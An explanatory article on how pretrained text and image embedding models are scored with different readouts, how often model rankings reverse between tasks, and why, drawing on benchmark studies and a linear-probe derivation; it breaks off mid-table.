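# Comparing pretrained representation models across many tasks, and why one task can mislead

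## What a pretrained representation is and how it is scored

A pretrained representation model is a neural network that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, called the input's representation or embedding. Inputs with similar content usually get nearby vectors, so a computer can search, sort or group documents and pictures by comparing vectors instead of raw text or pixels. People who build search engines or classifiers on these vectors usually choose a model by its published scores. But each score measures performance on one task, and the model that scores highest on one task often falls behind other models on another.

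### From an input to a vector

EmbeddingGemma 2, an open model from Google, is one example for text. Given the sentence "The invoice is overdue," the model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes these vectors through 24 layers, where each token's vector picks up information from the tokens on both sides. The model then averages the token vectors into one (mean pooling), maps that average to 768 numbers, and rescales the result to length 1 (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026, *EmbeddingGemma 2*). The output is 768 numbers whether the input is a four-word sentence or a report of several pages.

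The standard way to compare two such vectors x and y is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If both vectors have length 1, the denominator is 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. A good model should give "The invoice is overdue" and "Payment is late" a high similarity, even though they share only one word.

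A ResNet-50, an older and much-studied type of vision network, can turn an image into 2,048 numbers. In *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2020) shrink each photograph until its shorter side measures 224 pixels, then feed the central square to the network. Training, rather than a person, determines what the numbers respond to. EmbeddingGemma 2 also accepts images, audio and video, and places them in the same 768-number space as text, so a caption and a photograph can be compared directly.

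One checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights) can serve many uses, partly because it need not be trained for any of them. In self-supervised learning, the network learns from unlabelled data, for example by predicting a hidden word or giving similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with supervised learning, which trains a network on a task chosen and labelled in advance. It gives medicine as a field that benefits from self-supervised learning, because labels there are expensive and the eventual task may be unknown. Other developers train on many tasks at once. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model trained this way, whose 3,072-number vectors are meant for retrieval, clustering, classification and ranking.

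The other reason is that reuse saves computation. The computationally intensive training happens once, a user can compute and store the vectors for a whole collection, and each new application adds only a small component on top. But a vector of fixed size keeps some differences between inputs and loses others, and a difference that is irrelevant to one application may be essential to another.

### Readouts

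The readout is the procedure that turns a vector into an answer. Papers also call it an evaluation protocol or a transfer strategy.

The simplest readout is nearest neighbours. It stores the vectors of all labelled training examples, finds the k most similar to a new input's vector, and predicts their most frequent label. A common refinement gives closer neighbours more weight. The method needs no training and little tuning, which Balestriero and colleagues count as its great advantage.

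A linear probe keeps the model's own weights frozen and trains only a small linear classifier. For each class, the classifier learns a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, and it predicts the class with the highest sum. If the target is a quantity instead of a class, linear regression replaces the classifier. The probe takes little compute, and since a linear classifier can do little by itself, a high score has to come largely from the representation. Ericsson and colleagues use logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. They try 45 strengths of the penalty on large weights, choose the best on a held-out part of the training data, and refit on all the training data before evaluating on the test images. Some researchers replace the linear classifier with a small network of two or three layers, which can use information that a linear classifier misses but also overfits more easily.

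Few-shot prototypes are suited to tasks with few labelled examples. The readout averages the vectors of each class's examples to get a prototype, then assigns each new input to the class with the nearest prototype. Results from so few examples are noisy, so the experimenter repeats the test many times. In one such test, Ericsson and colleagues draw five classes with 20 labelled images each, classify 15 more images per class, and average the accuracy over 600 draws. Papers call this set-up "5-way 20-shot".

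Fine-tuning unfreezes the pretrained weights and trains the whole network, along with the new output layer, on the task's labelled data. This often gives the highest scores, but it takes the most computation. Balestriero and colleagues mention recipes that use between a fifth and twice as much computation as the pretraining itself. Unlike the other readouts, fine-tuning measures how good a starting point the pretrained model was. In the study by Ericsson and colleagues, one ResNet-50 recognises car models with 44.92% accuracy through a linear probe and 82.61% after fine-tuning, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which readout produced it.

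In retrieval, the model embeds every query and every document in a collection, and the system ranks the documents by their cosine similarity to the query. Each text given to EmbeddingGemma 2 should have a short prefix that marks it as a query or a document, so the user has to know which role the text plays. The usual metric is nDCG@10, which scores the first ten results and gives more credit for relevant documents nearer the top.

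Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022), in *MTEB*, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, fix one readout and one main metric for each kind of use:

| Task type | How the vectors yield an answer | Main metric |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Logistic regression on the vectors | Accuracy |
| Clustering | The k-means algorithm groups the vectors | V-measure (match between groups and true labels) |
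| Pair classification | Cosine similarity of two texts, compared with a threshold | Average precision |
| Reranking | Sorting a short list by similarity to a query | Mean average precision |
| Retrieval | Sorting a whole collection by similarity to a query | nDCG@10 |
| Semantic textual similarity | Cosine similarity of two sentences | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
| Bitext mining | Finding the closest sentence in another language | F1 (balance of precision and recall) |
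| Summarization | Similarity of a machine summary to the closest human one | Spearman correlation with human ratings |

Only the classification row involves training on labels. Scores in the other rows depend only on the geometry of the vectors, apart from an occasional threshold. The scheme is still in use. *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) tests text models on seven of the eight types, all but bitext mining.

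### Tasks, suites and the score matrix

A task is one dataset with its labels and its metric. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019) defines a task more formally as a data distribution paired with an evaluation procedure that takes a predictor and returns a single number. An instance is one example within a task, such as a labeled photograph or a search query. A task type is a group of similar tasks, like each row of the table above.

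Papers use these terms differently. Muennighoff and colleagues call a task type a "task" and a task a "dataset", so their 8 tasks and 58 datasets are 8 task types and 58 tasks under the definition above. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025), the multilingual successor to MTEB, counts a dataset together with its evaluation code as one task, which matches the definition here.

For years, computer vision researchers compared models mainly by their accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, often using a linear probe. Text models were similarly judged mainly on semantic textual similarity. Muennighoff and colleagues complain that well-known models were released with scores on little else, so nobody could tell how well they would do at search or clustering. Researchers responded by building suites of many tasks. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gathered nine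 English tasks, from judging the sentiment of film reviews to deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and ranked systems by their average score. A year later, the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) of Zhai and colleagues did something similar for images, with 19 tasks. MTEB followed in 2022 and compared 33 text models, none of which was best on every task. By 2025 its successor had more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. Suites now exist for other kinds of data, including *MVEB* (2026) for video, and Schechter Vera and colleagues report results for EmbeddingGemma 2 on seven suites.

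Running several models on several tasks produces a score matrix, with one row per model and one column per task. The matrix below includes five of the fourteen models in the study by Ericsson and colleagues. Cars contains photographs sorted by car model, and Pets contains photographs sorted by breed of cat or dog. All scores are percentages from a linear readout.

| Model | ImageNet | Cars | Pets |
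|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 77.20 | 44.92 | 91.45 |
| SwAV | 75.30 | 54.06 | 87.60 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 75.20 | 58.60 | 89.36 |
| BYOL | 74.30 | 56.40 | 89.10 |
| SimCLR-v2 | 71.70 | 50.37 | 84.72 |

The first model was trained with ImageNet's labels, while the other four are self-supervised. SwAV and DeepCluster-v2 group similar images and train the network to predict each image's group. BYOL trains one network to predict another network's output for a different view of the same image. SimCLR-v2 trains a network to produce similar representations for two views of the same image and dissimilar ones for different images.

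These models are old, and nobody would shortlist them today, but they are a useful example because they have so much in common. All five are ResNet-50 networks with 23.5 million parameters, trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, so neither network size nor the number of images can explain why one beats another. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the length of training and the method of altering the images differed between models.

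The supervised model ranks first of the five on ImageNet and Pets but last on Cars, where it trails DeepCluster-v2 by almost 14 points. Its ImageNet lead may partly reflect its training on ImageNet labels, which the other four models never had. The ranking of those four also changes from task to task. SwAV leads them by a tenth of a point on ImageNet but is third among them on Cars and Pets.

Scores should be compared down a column rather than across a row, because the columns were not produced in the same way. The Cars figures are the percentage of all test images classified correctly, the Pets figures are accuracies calculated for each breed and then averaged, and the ImageNet figures are those reported by each model's developers. The gap between BYOL's 89.10 on Pets and 56.40 on Cars mostly reflects how hard the two tasks are.

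A ranking reversal occurs when model A scores above model B on one task and below it on another. Reversals also occur among current models. On the multilingual version of MTEB, Shanbhogue and colleagues report an average of 69.9 for Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and 58.5 for voyage-3.5, a commercial text model. On instruction retrieval, one of the benchmark's task types, Gemini Embedding 2 scores only 2.9, while voyage-3.5 scores 6.5.

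### Comparing two rankings

Five models make ten pairs. Between ImageNet and Cars, six of the ten reverse: the supervised model changes places with each of the other four, and SwAV falls behind both DeepCluster-v2 and BYOL. Kendall's tau condenses such a count into one number. If C pairs have the same order on both tasks, D pairs have opposite orders, and there are n models without ties, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

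The denominator is the number of pairs. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average when they are unrelated. For ImageNet and Cars, tau is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. Two pairs reverse between ImageNet and Pets, so tau is 0.6. Four reverse between Cars and Pets, so tau is 0.2. With so few models the measure is coarse, because reversing one pair changes tau by 0.2.

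What makes tau handy is that it converts straight into a share of reversals. Call that share q. The share of pairs with the same order is then 1 − q, so

τ = (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q, and therefore q = (1 − τ)/2

A tau of 0.52 gives q = 0.48/2 = 0.24, so 24% of model pairs are ranked in opposite order on the two tasks. A tau of 0.76 gives q = 0.24/2 = 0.12, or 12% of pairs. If someone uses a published ranking from another task to choose between a typical pair of models, a tau of 0.52 means there is roughly a one-in-four chance that the ranking favors the wrong one. At a tau of 0, the chance is one in two.

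Many papers report Spearman correlation instead. It replaces each score by its rank and computes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. Without ties this comes to

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. From ImageNet to Cars the five models move by 4, 1, 2, 2 and 1 places. The squares add up to 26, and ρ is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. Squaring gives long falls extra weight: the supervised model's drop from first to fifth supplies 16 of the 26. Between Cars and Pets, Spearman correlation is exactly 0 although tau is 0.2, so a value of one should not be read as a value of the other, and Spearman correlation has no equally simple translation into a share of reversed pairs.

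MTEB also uses Spearman correlation as the metric within a single task, where it measures how good one model is by comparing the model's similarity values with human ratings across instances. Between two columns of a score matrix, it measures how similarly two tasks rank a set of models. Like tau, it ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so the tenth of a point between SwAV and DeepCluster-v2 on ImageNet counts as a full difference in rank.

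## How far model rankings change from one task to another

The five models in the previous section often changed places between tasks, but five models and three tasks are too few to show how common such reversals are. In some larger studies, nearly every pair of models keeps its order from one task to the next, while in others about half of the pairs reverse, as they would by chance. The difference depends mostly on which models the researchers compared and how much the tasks had in common.

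### Fourteen models on forty tasks

Ericsson and colleagues tested whether ImageNet accuracy predicts how their 14 networks, 13 of them self-supervised, perform on 40 other tasks. For many-shot recognition, where the readout learns from thousands of labelled images, they used 11 collections of photographs, including Cars and Pets. For few-shot recognition, they used ten of the same collections and added four specialised ones: diseased crops, satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays. They also tested object detection, in which a system draws a box around each object and names it, and two kinds of dense prediction, which requires an answer for every pixel. In surface normal estimation, the answer is the direction the surface faces, and in semantic segmentation, it is the kind of thing the pixel belongs to.

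They measured agreement with Pearson's correlation r, which is 1 when all points fall on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear trend. Before computing it, they converted each accuracy p to its log-odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The conversion gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, adds 0.70. For recognition, they averaged the log-odds over all datasets in a group before comparing them with ImageNet, and Ericsson and colleagues obtained these correlations:

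| Test | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Many-shot recognition, linear probe | 0.93 |
| Many-shot recognition, fine-tuning | 0.86 |
| Few-shot recognition, ten general collections | 0.83 |
| Object detection, most of the network frozen | 0.79 |
| Few-shot recognition, four specialised collections | 0.61 |
| Surface normal estimation | 0.43 |
| Object detection, fine-tuning | 0.33 |
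| Semantic segmentation | 0.19 |

ImageNet accuracy predicts performance well on other recognition tasks but poorly on tasks that depend on exact position. Even within detection, its correlation with performance falls from 0.79 to 0.37 when the minimum overlap required between the predicted and true boxes rises from 50% to 75%.

The table covers only 14 models, and several are successive versions of one method. With so few models, a correlation of 0.43 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of −0.13 to 0.78. The table is therefore good evidence that prediction gets worse further down, but not good evidence for the exact order of the lower rows.

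The published scores also show how often the ImageNet ranking would lead to the wrong choice between two models, which a correlation does not measure. The fourteen models form 91 pairs, and the last column below gives the number of pairs whose order on ImageNet reverses on the other task.

| Task | Readout | Correlation with ImageNet | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | Linear probe | 0.98 | 7 of 91 (8%) |
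| Cars | Linear probe | 0.82 | 16 of 91 (18%) |
| Crop diseases | Few-shot prototypes | 0.69 | 18 of 91 (20%) |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | Few-shot prototypes | 0.66 | 20 of 91 (22%) |
| Chest X-rays | Few-shot prototypes | 0.52 | 28 of 90 (31%), one tie |
| Semantic segmentation | Fine-tuning | 0.19 | 49 of 91 (54%) |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | Few-shot prototypes | 0.05 | 52 of 91 (57%) |

On the skin-lesion task, MoCo-v1, an early self-supervised model with the second-lowest ImageNet accuracy of the 14, comes first with 53.79%. SwAV, the best self-supervised model on ImageNet, comes twelfth with 47.08%. The 95% confidence intervals are about half a point either way, so random sampling of test images cannot explain the gap of almost seven points. MoCo-v1 also stays about five points ahead with 5 or 50 labelled images per class instead of 20. Ericsson and colleagues suggest that skin lesions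 are the least like ImageNet of the four specialised collections, because the pictures show texture without clear structure.

The X-ray result is weaker evidence because all 14 models score between 25% and 32% on a test where guessing would give 20%, and many of the gaps between them are smaller than the margins of error. On segmentation, PCL-v1 ranks first, even though it has the lowest average on many-shot recognition with a linear probe. The supervised model, which ranks first on ImageNet, is second to last on segmentation.

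Even the 18% for Cars understates how often rankings reverse among strong models, which are usually the only ones on a shortlist. Among the five models in the previous section, six of the ten pairs reversed between ImageNet and Cars. Much of the agreement across all 14 models comes from pairs such as PIRL and BYOL, which are more than 12 points apart on ImageNet, a gap wide enough to rank them without a second benchmark.

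### Evidence that rankings carry over

Rankings of supervised networks have agreed much more closely across tasks. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared 16 such networks on 12 datasets of photographs. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer accuracy was 0.99 with a linear probe and 0.96 after fine-tuning, even though the networks' ImageNet accuracies were all between 71.6% and 80.8%.

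However, both figures refer to the average over the 12 datasets. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each dataset, so an average is usually easier to predict than a single task. The data of Ericsson and colleagues show the same effect. With a linear probe, ImageNet accuracy correlates at 0.93 with the average of the 11 many-shot datasets, but its correlations with single datasets range from 0.72 to 0.98, and eight of the 11 are below 0.93. A high correlation with an average is therefore more reassuring for someone who wants a generally useful model than for someone who has one particular task.

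Kornblith and colleagues got the 0.99 correlation after retraining all 16 networks themselves with the same settings. When they used publicly available checkpoints instead, the correlation for the linear probe was low and not statistically significant. They traced the problem to four training choices that differed between checkpoints, including label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct label. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but the difference in transfer accuracy between the usual settings and the best ones was about as large as the difference between the worst and best networks. Fine-tuning made the effect smaller. Most users of frozen representations work with published checkpoints, so the low correlation is more relevant to them.

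Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset that resembles ImageNet in size but little else. It has 1,000 classes, none of them from ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. The images come from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images, and software chose them by comparing each caption with the definition of a class. No person checked the labels. They trained nine architectures on it from scratch, from AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, to much newer designs, and gave each the same tuning budget. Accuracy was far lower than on ImageNet, at about 60% for the best network compared with 85%. But the nine networks ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets, with no reversals among the 36 pairs and a Kendall's tau of 1.

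*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of what benchmark scores can justify, describes the same pattern in other alternatives to ImageNet, where absolute accuracy drops sharply but the ranking of networks stays largely stable. ImageNet scores are therefore stronger evidence of which network is better than of how accurate a network will be on other datasets.

ImageNot is indirect evidence for choosing between pretrained representations, though. Each network learned from ImageNot's own training images before the test, so the experiment compares network designs rather than the vectors that a finished model produces. Salaudeen and Hardt also picked architectures that marked a notable change in design. On ImageNet, these architectures span 28 points, with an average gap of 3.5 points from one to the next, and gaps of that size are less likely to reverse on a new dataset than gaps of half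 a point.

How much rankings change also depends on the amount of training data. When Kornblith and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on each of the 12 datasets, accuracy on those datasets had a correlation of only 0.55 with ImageNet accuracy. The correlation was 0.29 on the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images and 0.86 on the larger ones. ImageNot has about a million images, so it belongs with the larger datasets.

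### Images from clinics, microscopes and satellites

Kornblith returned to the question five years later with two other researchers. All 12 datasets in the earlier study had come from the web, often through keyword searches on Flickr or Google. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), chose six that scientists and other organisations had assembled for a practical purpose. They fine-tuned 19 networks on each, with extensive tuning for every network. Across the full range of ImageNet accuracy, from 57% to 83%, better networks generally did better on the new tasks. Among the networks above 70%, the trend almost disappeared:

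| Dataset | What the images show | Correlation with ImageNet | Gain per 10 points of ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Proteins in cells, under a microscope | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Wild animals | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Skin lesions | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Diseased leaves | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| APTOS 2019 | Retinas of people screened for diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
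| EuroSAT | Land seen from satellites | 0.05 | 0.0 |

Gains are in points of each dataset's own metric, which runs from 0 to 100. Melanoma has the highest correlation but a gain of only half a point, so the order of the networks is somewhat predictable there but hardly matters. The correlation is lower on the protein images, but the choice of network makes a larger difference.

A low correlation can also mean that a task is too easy to separate the models. EuroSAT is probably an example, because the fine-tuned networks score between 98% and 99.4% on it. When Ericsson and colleagues tested 14 models on the same dataset with few-shot prototypes, the scores ranged from 75% to 92%, and ImageNet accuracy predicted them moderately well. So how well a task separates models may depend heavily on the readout.

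This explanation does not work for the retinal images, where there was room for improvement. Fang and colleagues compared their results with the public competition the dataset was made for, where the best entry scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with clinicians' grades. Their ResNet-50 scored 0.896 with larger images, extra training data and more varied image alterations. Inception-ResNet v2, a stronger network on ImageNet, also scored 0.896 with the same changes.

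### What varied among the models

The difference between these results and those of Kornblith and colleagues is hard to explain by the range of model quality alone. A narrow range tends to lower a correlation, but the 16 networks in the earlier study covered only nine points of ImageNet accuracy and still gave a correlation of 0.99. Fang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet accuracy predicts results on other images from the web much better than results on images from elsewhere. That is plausible, but the studies also differ in other ways. The earlier one correlated ImageNet accuracy with an average over 12 datasets, while the later one used single datasets and included vision transformers, a newer kind of network.

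In *One Network Doesn't Rule Them All*, Girish, Dey and colleagues (2022) varied the network and kept the training method fixed, the reverse of what Ericsson and colleagues had done. They built 69 variants of ResNet and 47 of MobileNet, a design for devices with little computing power, changing the number of layers, their width and their structure. They trained all 116 on ImageNet with the same method, SimCLR, and tested them on 11 tasks with a linear probe.

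Among the 69 ResNet variants, the Spearman correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.80 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, 0.77 on dog breeds, 0.35 on flowers and −0.29 on Cars. For Cars, ImageNet accuracy was therefore slightly misleading for choosing among these variants, although it was a fairly good guide to choosing among 14 models that differ in training, with a Pearson correlation of 0.82. Both studies used the same photographs, predictor and kind of readout. A statement that "ImageNet predicts performance on Cars" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of models it covers.

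Closeness to ImageNet matters in these data as well. About 90 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 also occur in ImageNet, either directly or as a broader category, and so do all 120 dog breeds. ImageNet has only two kinds of flower, ten classes of car and four of aircraft. But sharing classes with ImageNet does not guarantee that results carry over. Among the MobileNet variants, the correlation between ImageNet and CIFAR-100 was only 0.23.

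Part of the agreement among the ResNets may reflect size. Larger variants did better on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, where the correlations between size and accuracy were 0.85 and 0.87, but on aircraft the correlation was −0.37. Girish and colleagues trained each network for only 100 passes through the data to save computation, so longer training might have changed some of these results.

How well ImageNet accuracy predicts performance on other tasks can also depend on how the models were trained. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that it predicts few-shot performance well for self-supervised models but not for supervised ones. This may again be because the supervised models were trained on ImageNet labels. A ranking by ImageNet accuracy alone may therefore be unreliable for a shortlist that includes both types.

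### Image embeddings beyond ImageNet

More recent suites compare models with more varied origins. MTEB found that no text model is best on every task, and the same holds for image embeddings. *MIEB* (Xiao, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested 50 models on 130 tasks of eight types and found none that was best on all types.

Two families of models account for much of the pattern. CLIP-style models learn to match pictures with their captions. Other models start from a multimodal language model, which takes both images and text as input and generates text, and adapt it to produce vectors. EVA02-CLIP-bigE-14-plus belongs to the first family and E5-V to the second:

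| Task type | E5-V | EVA02-CLIP-bigE-14-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Document understanding | 62.7 | 32.3 |
| Visual semantic similarity, English | 79.3 | 72.0 |
| Linear probing | 74.5 | 86.0 |
| Zero-shot classification | 50.0 | 70.8 |
| Clustering | 70.0 | 92.4 |

Document understanding tests whether a model can find the right page among images of pages with text, tables and figures. E5-V scores almost twice as high as the CLIP-style model on this task, but more than 22 points lower on grouping similar pictures. E5-V is therefore the better choice of the two for searching scanned contracts, and the CLIP-style model is better for sorting holiday photographs. The overall average is little help in choosing between them. It ranks E5-V second and the CLIP-style model ninth, although the CLIP-style model has the highest clustering and linear probing scores among the 20 models with the best averages.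 Voyage-multimodal-3 has the best average but ranks eighteenth of those 20 on linear probing.

Zero-shot classification is similar to linear probing. It uses mostly the same datasets, but the system matches a picture to written class names without training a classifier. Among these 20 models, only 9 of 186 untied pairs (5%) reverse order between these two task types, while 99 of 188 (53%) do between linear probing and document understanding.

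Four of the 20 models come from multimodal language models. Without them, the share of model pairs that reverse order between linear probing and document understanding drops to 34% (40 of 119). Much of the disagreement is between those four models and the other 16, though a third of the pairs among the 16 still reverse. The count probably exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, because a model that is weak on one type of task can reach the top 20 only by being strong on others.

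### When one task has predicted the others

Model rankings have changed least between tasks when the second task nearly repeated the first. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested published networks on newly collected images of the same classes. On one of the new test sets, none of the 13 best networks moved more than one place. Four of the 78 pairs among them swapped order, and the networks in each of those pairs had scored within 0.1 points of each other on the original test.

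*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (November 2026) also found that image classifiers rank similarly whether they are tested on only the hardest pairing or on all 64 label combinations. On a new set of images, accuracy on the hardest pairing had a correlation of 0.928 with ImageNet accuracy, compared with 0.873 for accuracy on all combinations. Some classifiers changed places, but none by enough to meet the study's criterion for a reliable reversal.

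That criterion is a useful precaution. The earlier counts of reversed pairs do not use it, and some of the seven reversals on Pets involve gaps of less than a tenth of a point. Some of the reversals on skin lesions and documents involve gaps many times larger.

Two tasks that look different can also rank models similarly if they depend on the same ability. In MIEB's visual version of semantic similarity, the sentences are pictures of text, so a model has to read them before it can compare them. Xiao and colleagues found that image encoders' scores on this task correlated at more than 0.99 with the scores of multimodal language models using the same encoders on tests of reading text in images, such as OCRBench and TextVQA. A test of the encoder alone, which takes little compute, could therefore help developers choose an encoder for a much larger system.

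How well a ranking on one task predicts the ranking on another depends as much on the models being compared as on the tasks. Predictions have been most accurate for models that share a training recipe and differ clearly in quality, and for the average of many similar tasks. They have been least accurate for strong models of different origins on one unusual task. Ericsson and colleagues similarly consider it safe to choose the self-supervised model that leads on ImageNet for recognising structured objects in photographs. They warn that the next ImageNet leader may not be the best choice for detection and dense prediction. For textures and unstructured images, they recommend comparing the candidates on the task itself.

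## Why a model can win on one task and lose on another

Two models that keep different information about the same inputs will suit different tasks. For a linear probe, a few lines of algebra make this precise and show that it is normal for the models' ranking to reverse between tasks. The information a real model keeps depends on how its developers trained it. The evidence for this comes from experiments on image networks and document search.

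### What a linear probe can fit

Suppose a task has N training examples with labels of +1 or −1, stored in a column y. Put the model's vectors in a table F, with one row per example and one column per number in the vector, and subtract each column's mean so that the features are centred. A linear probe with squared error chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

L = ‖Fw + b − y‖² / N

The best constant is the mean of the labels. Subtract it from y and call the result y₀. The probe now has to bring Fw as close as possible to y₀. As w varies, Fw runs through every weighted sum of F's columns, and these sums form a flat subspace of N-dimensional space, called the span of the features. The closest point to y₀ in the span is its perpendicular projection Py₀, where P is the matrix that projects onto the span. The leftover error is at right angles to Py₀, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

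min L = ‖y₀‖²/N − ‖Py₀‖²/N = constant − y′Py/N

where y′ is y written as a row. The last step uses two facts about P: projecting twice is the same as projecting once, and a column of equal numbers projects to zero because the features are centred. Patel and Balestriero (2025), in *taskpriors*, prove the general version, which covers any number of classes.

The constant depends only on the labels, so any difference between two models on a task comes from y′Py, the squared length of the part of the labels that the features can reproduce. A direction in which the vectors barely vary counts as much as one in which they vary a lot, because the probe can give it a large weight. But most probes in practice penalise large weights, so low-variance directions count for less.

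Four pictures are enough for a complete reversal. Take a red car, a red van, a blue car and a blue van, in that order. Model A turns each picture into a single number that records colour, (1, 1, −1, −1), and model B into one that records the type of vehicle, (1, −1, 1, −1). With a single feature f of this kind, y′Py is (f · y)²/4, and the errors are easy to work out:

| Task | Labels y | Error of A | Error of B |
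|---|---|---|---|
| Red or blue? | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Car or van? | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| Red car and blue van against the other two | (1, −1, −1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Blue van against the rest | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each model is perfect on the task that the other cannot fit at all. A probe that ignored the pictures and always predicted 0 would get an error of 1 on the first three tasks.

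### Why reversals are the normal case

There are 16 ways to label four pictures with +1 or −1. A wins on two of them, B wins on two, and they tie on the other 12. This balance follows from a general rule.

Write out y′Py as the sum of P_ij y_i y_j over all pairs of examples i and j, and average it over all 2^N labellings. When i and j differ, y_i y_j is +1 as often as −1, so those terms average to zero. When i equals j, y_i y_j is always 1. The average is therefore the sum of the diagonal entries of P, called its trace, and the trace of a projection equals the number of dimensions it projects onto. If models A and B span equally many dimensions,

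average of y′(P_A − P_B)y = trace(P_A) − trace(P_B) = 0

Because the difference between the models averages to zero across labellings, either they tie on every labelling or some labellings favour A and others favour B. A tie on every labelling would require every off-diagonal entry of P_A − P_B to be zero. Each row of that matrix sums to zero because the features are centred, so the diagonal entries would have to be zero too. Two such models therefore avoid reversals only if their features span the same directions.

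It matters whether the two models span the same number of dimensions, because the one that spans more has lower error on average. If its span also contains the other model's span, it never has higher error on any labelling. If neither span contains the other, each model has lower error on some regression task, because the target can be a direction that only that model spans.

The argument is about training error, which is a poor guide when labelled data are scarce. A model with 768 independent features can fit any labelling of 500 examples perfectly, so two such models both reach zero training error but may still differ greatly on new examples.

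It also treats all labellings as equally likely, though almost all of them are arbitrary divisions that nobody would want to predict. One model could be better on every task people care about and worse only on arbitrary ones. This is compatible with the close agreement Kornblith and colleagues found across 12 datasets of web photographs, since those datasets are a tiny and closely related sample of the possible tasks. Patel and Balestriero instead give more weight to labellings that group similar inputs, to estimate performance on untested tasks.

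The argument shows that reversals exist, but not that they are large. On a random labelling of 10,000 examples, a model with 768 independent features fits about 7.7% of the variation in the labels. The gap between two such models is typically half a percentage point or less. Reversals as large as the one between ImageNet and Cars require labels that correlate with information one model has kept and the other has lost.

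### Information that training removes

Self-supervised training that matches altered copies of a picture is designed to remove some information. Developers choose the alterations, known as data augmentation. If the alterations change the colours at random, the network can do well only by making its vectors more invariant to colour, meaning that they hardly change when the colours do. This helps on tasks where colour is irrelevant, because the readout has fewer accidental differences to overfit, but it hurts on tasks where colour determines the label.

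Ericsson and colleagues looked for this effect in their 14 networks by trying to recover pictures from the vectors. For each picture, they trained a second network to draw an image whose vector matched the original's. The images recovered from the supervised network had much cleaner colour than those from the self-supervised ones. They suspected that the heavy colour changes used in self-supervised training were the cause, and warned against using such features carelessly where colour matters. But the supervised network had also learned from labels, so the comparison could not isolate the cause.

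Ericsson and Gouk (2021) ran a more controlled test in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*. They trained three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method, for 200 passes through the data, varying only the augmentation. The "spatial" network saw random crops and mirror images, the "appearance" network saw changes in colour and blur, and the "default" network saw all of these.

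The networks became invariant to roughly the kinds of changes used in their training. When Ericsson and Gouk turned photographs grey, the average cosine similarity between the old and new vectors was 1.00 for the appearance network and 0.65 for the spatial one. When they rotated the photographs, the similarity was 0.09 for the appearance network and 0.70 for the spatial one, although neither had been trained on rotations. The grouping is not perfect, however, because the spatial network's vectors changed less than the appearance network's when a spotlight moved around an object, even though lighting sounds like a matter of appearance.

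A second test measured what a readout could still recover from the vectors. On pictures of an object under a coloured spotlight, the spatial network's vectors predicted the spotlight's colour with an R² of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The appearance network's vectors scored 0.22. But the appearance network's vectors were better at predicting the object's rotation around one axis, with an R² of 0.80 compared with 0.66 for the spatial network's.

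The same trade-off appeared on ordinary tasks with a linear readout. The first three rows below are accuracies and the last three are R² values:

| Task | Spatial | Appearance | Default | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Objects (Caltech-101) | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Species of flower (Flowers) | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
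| Positions of facial features (300W) | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
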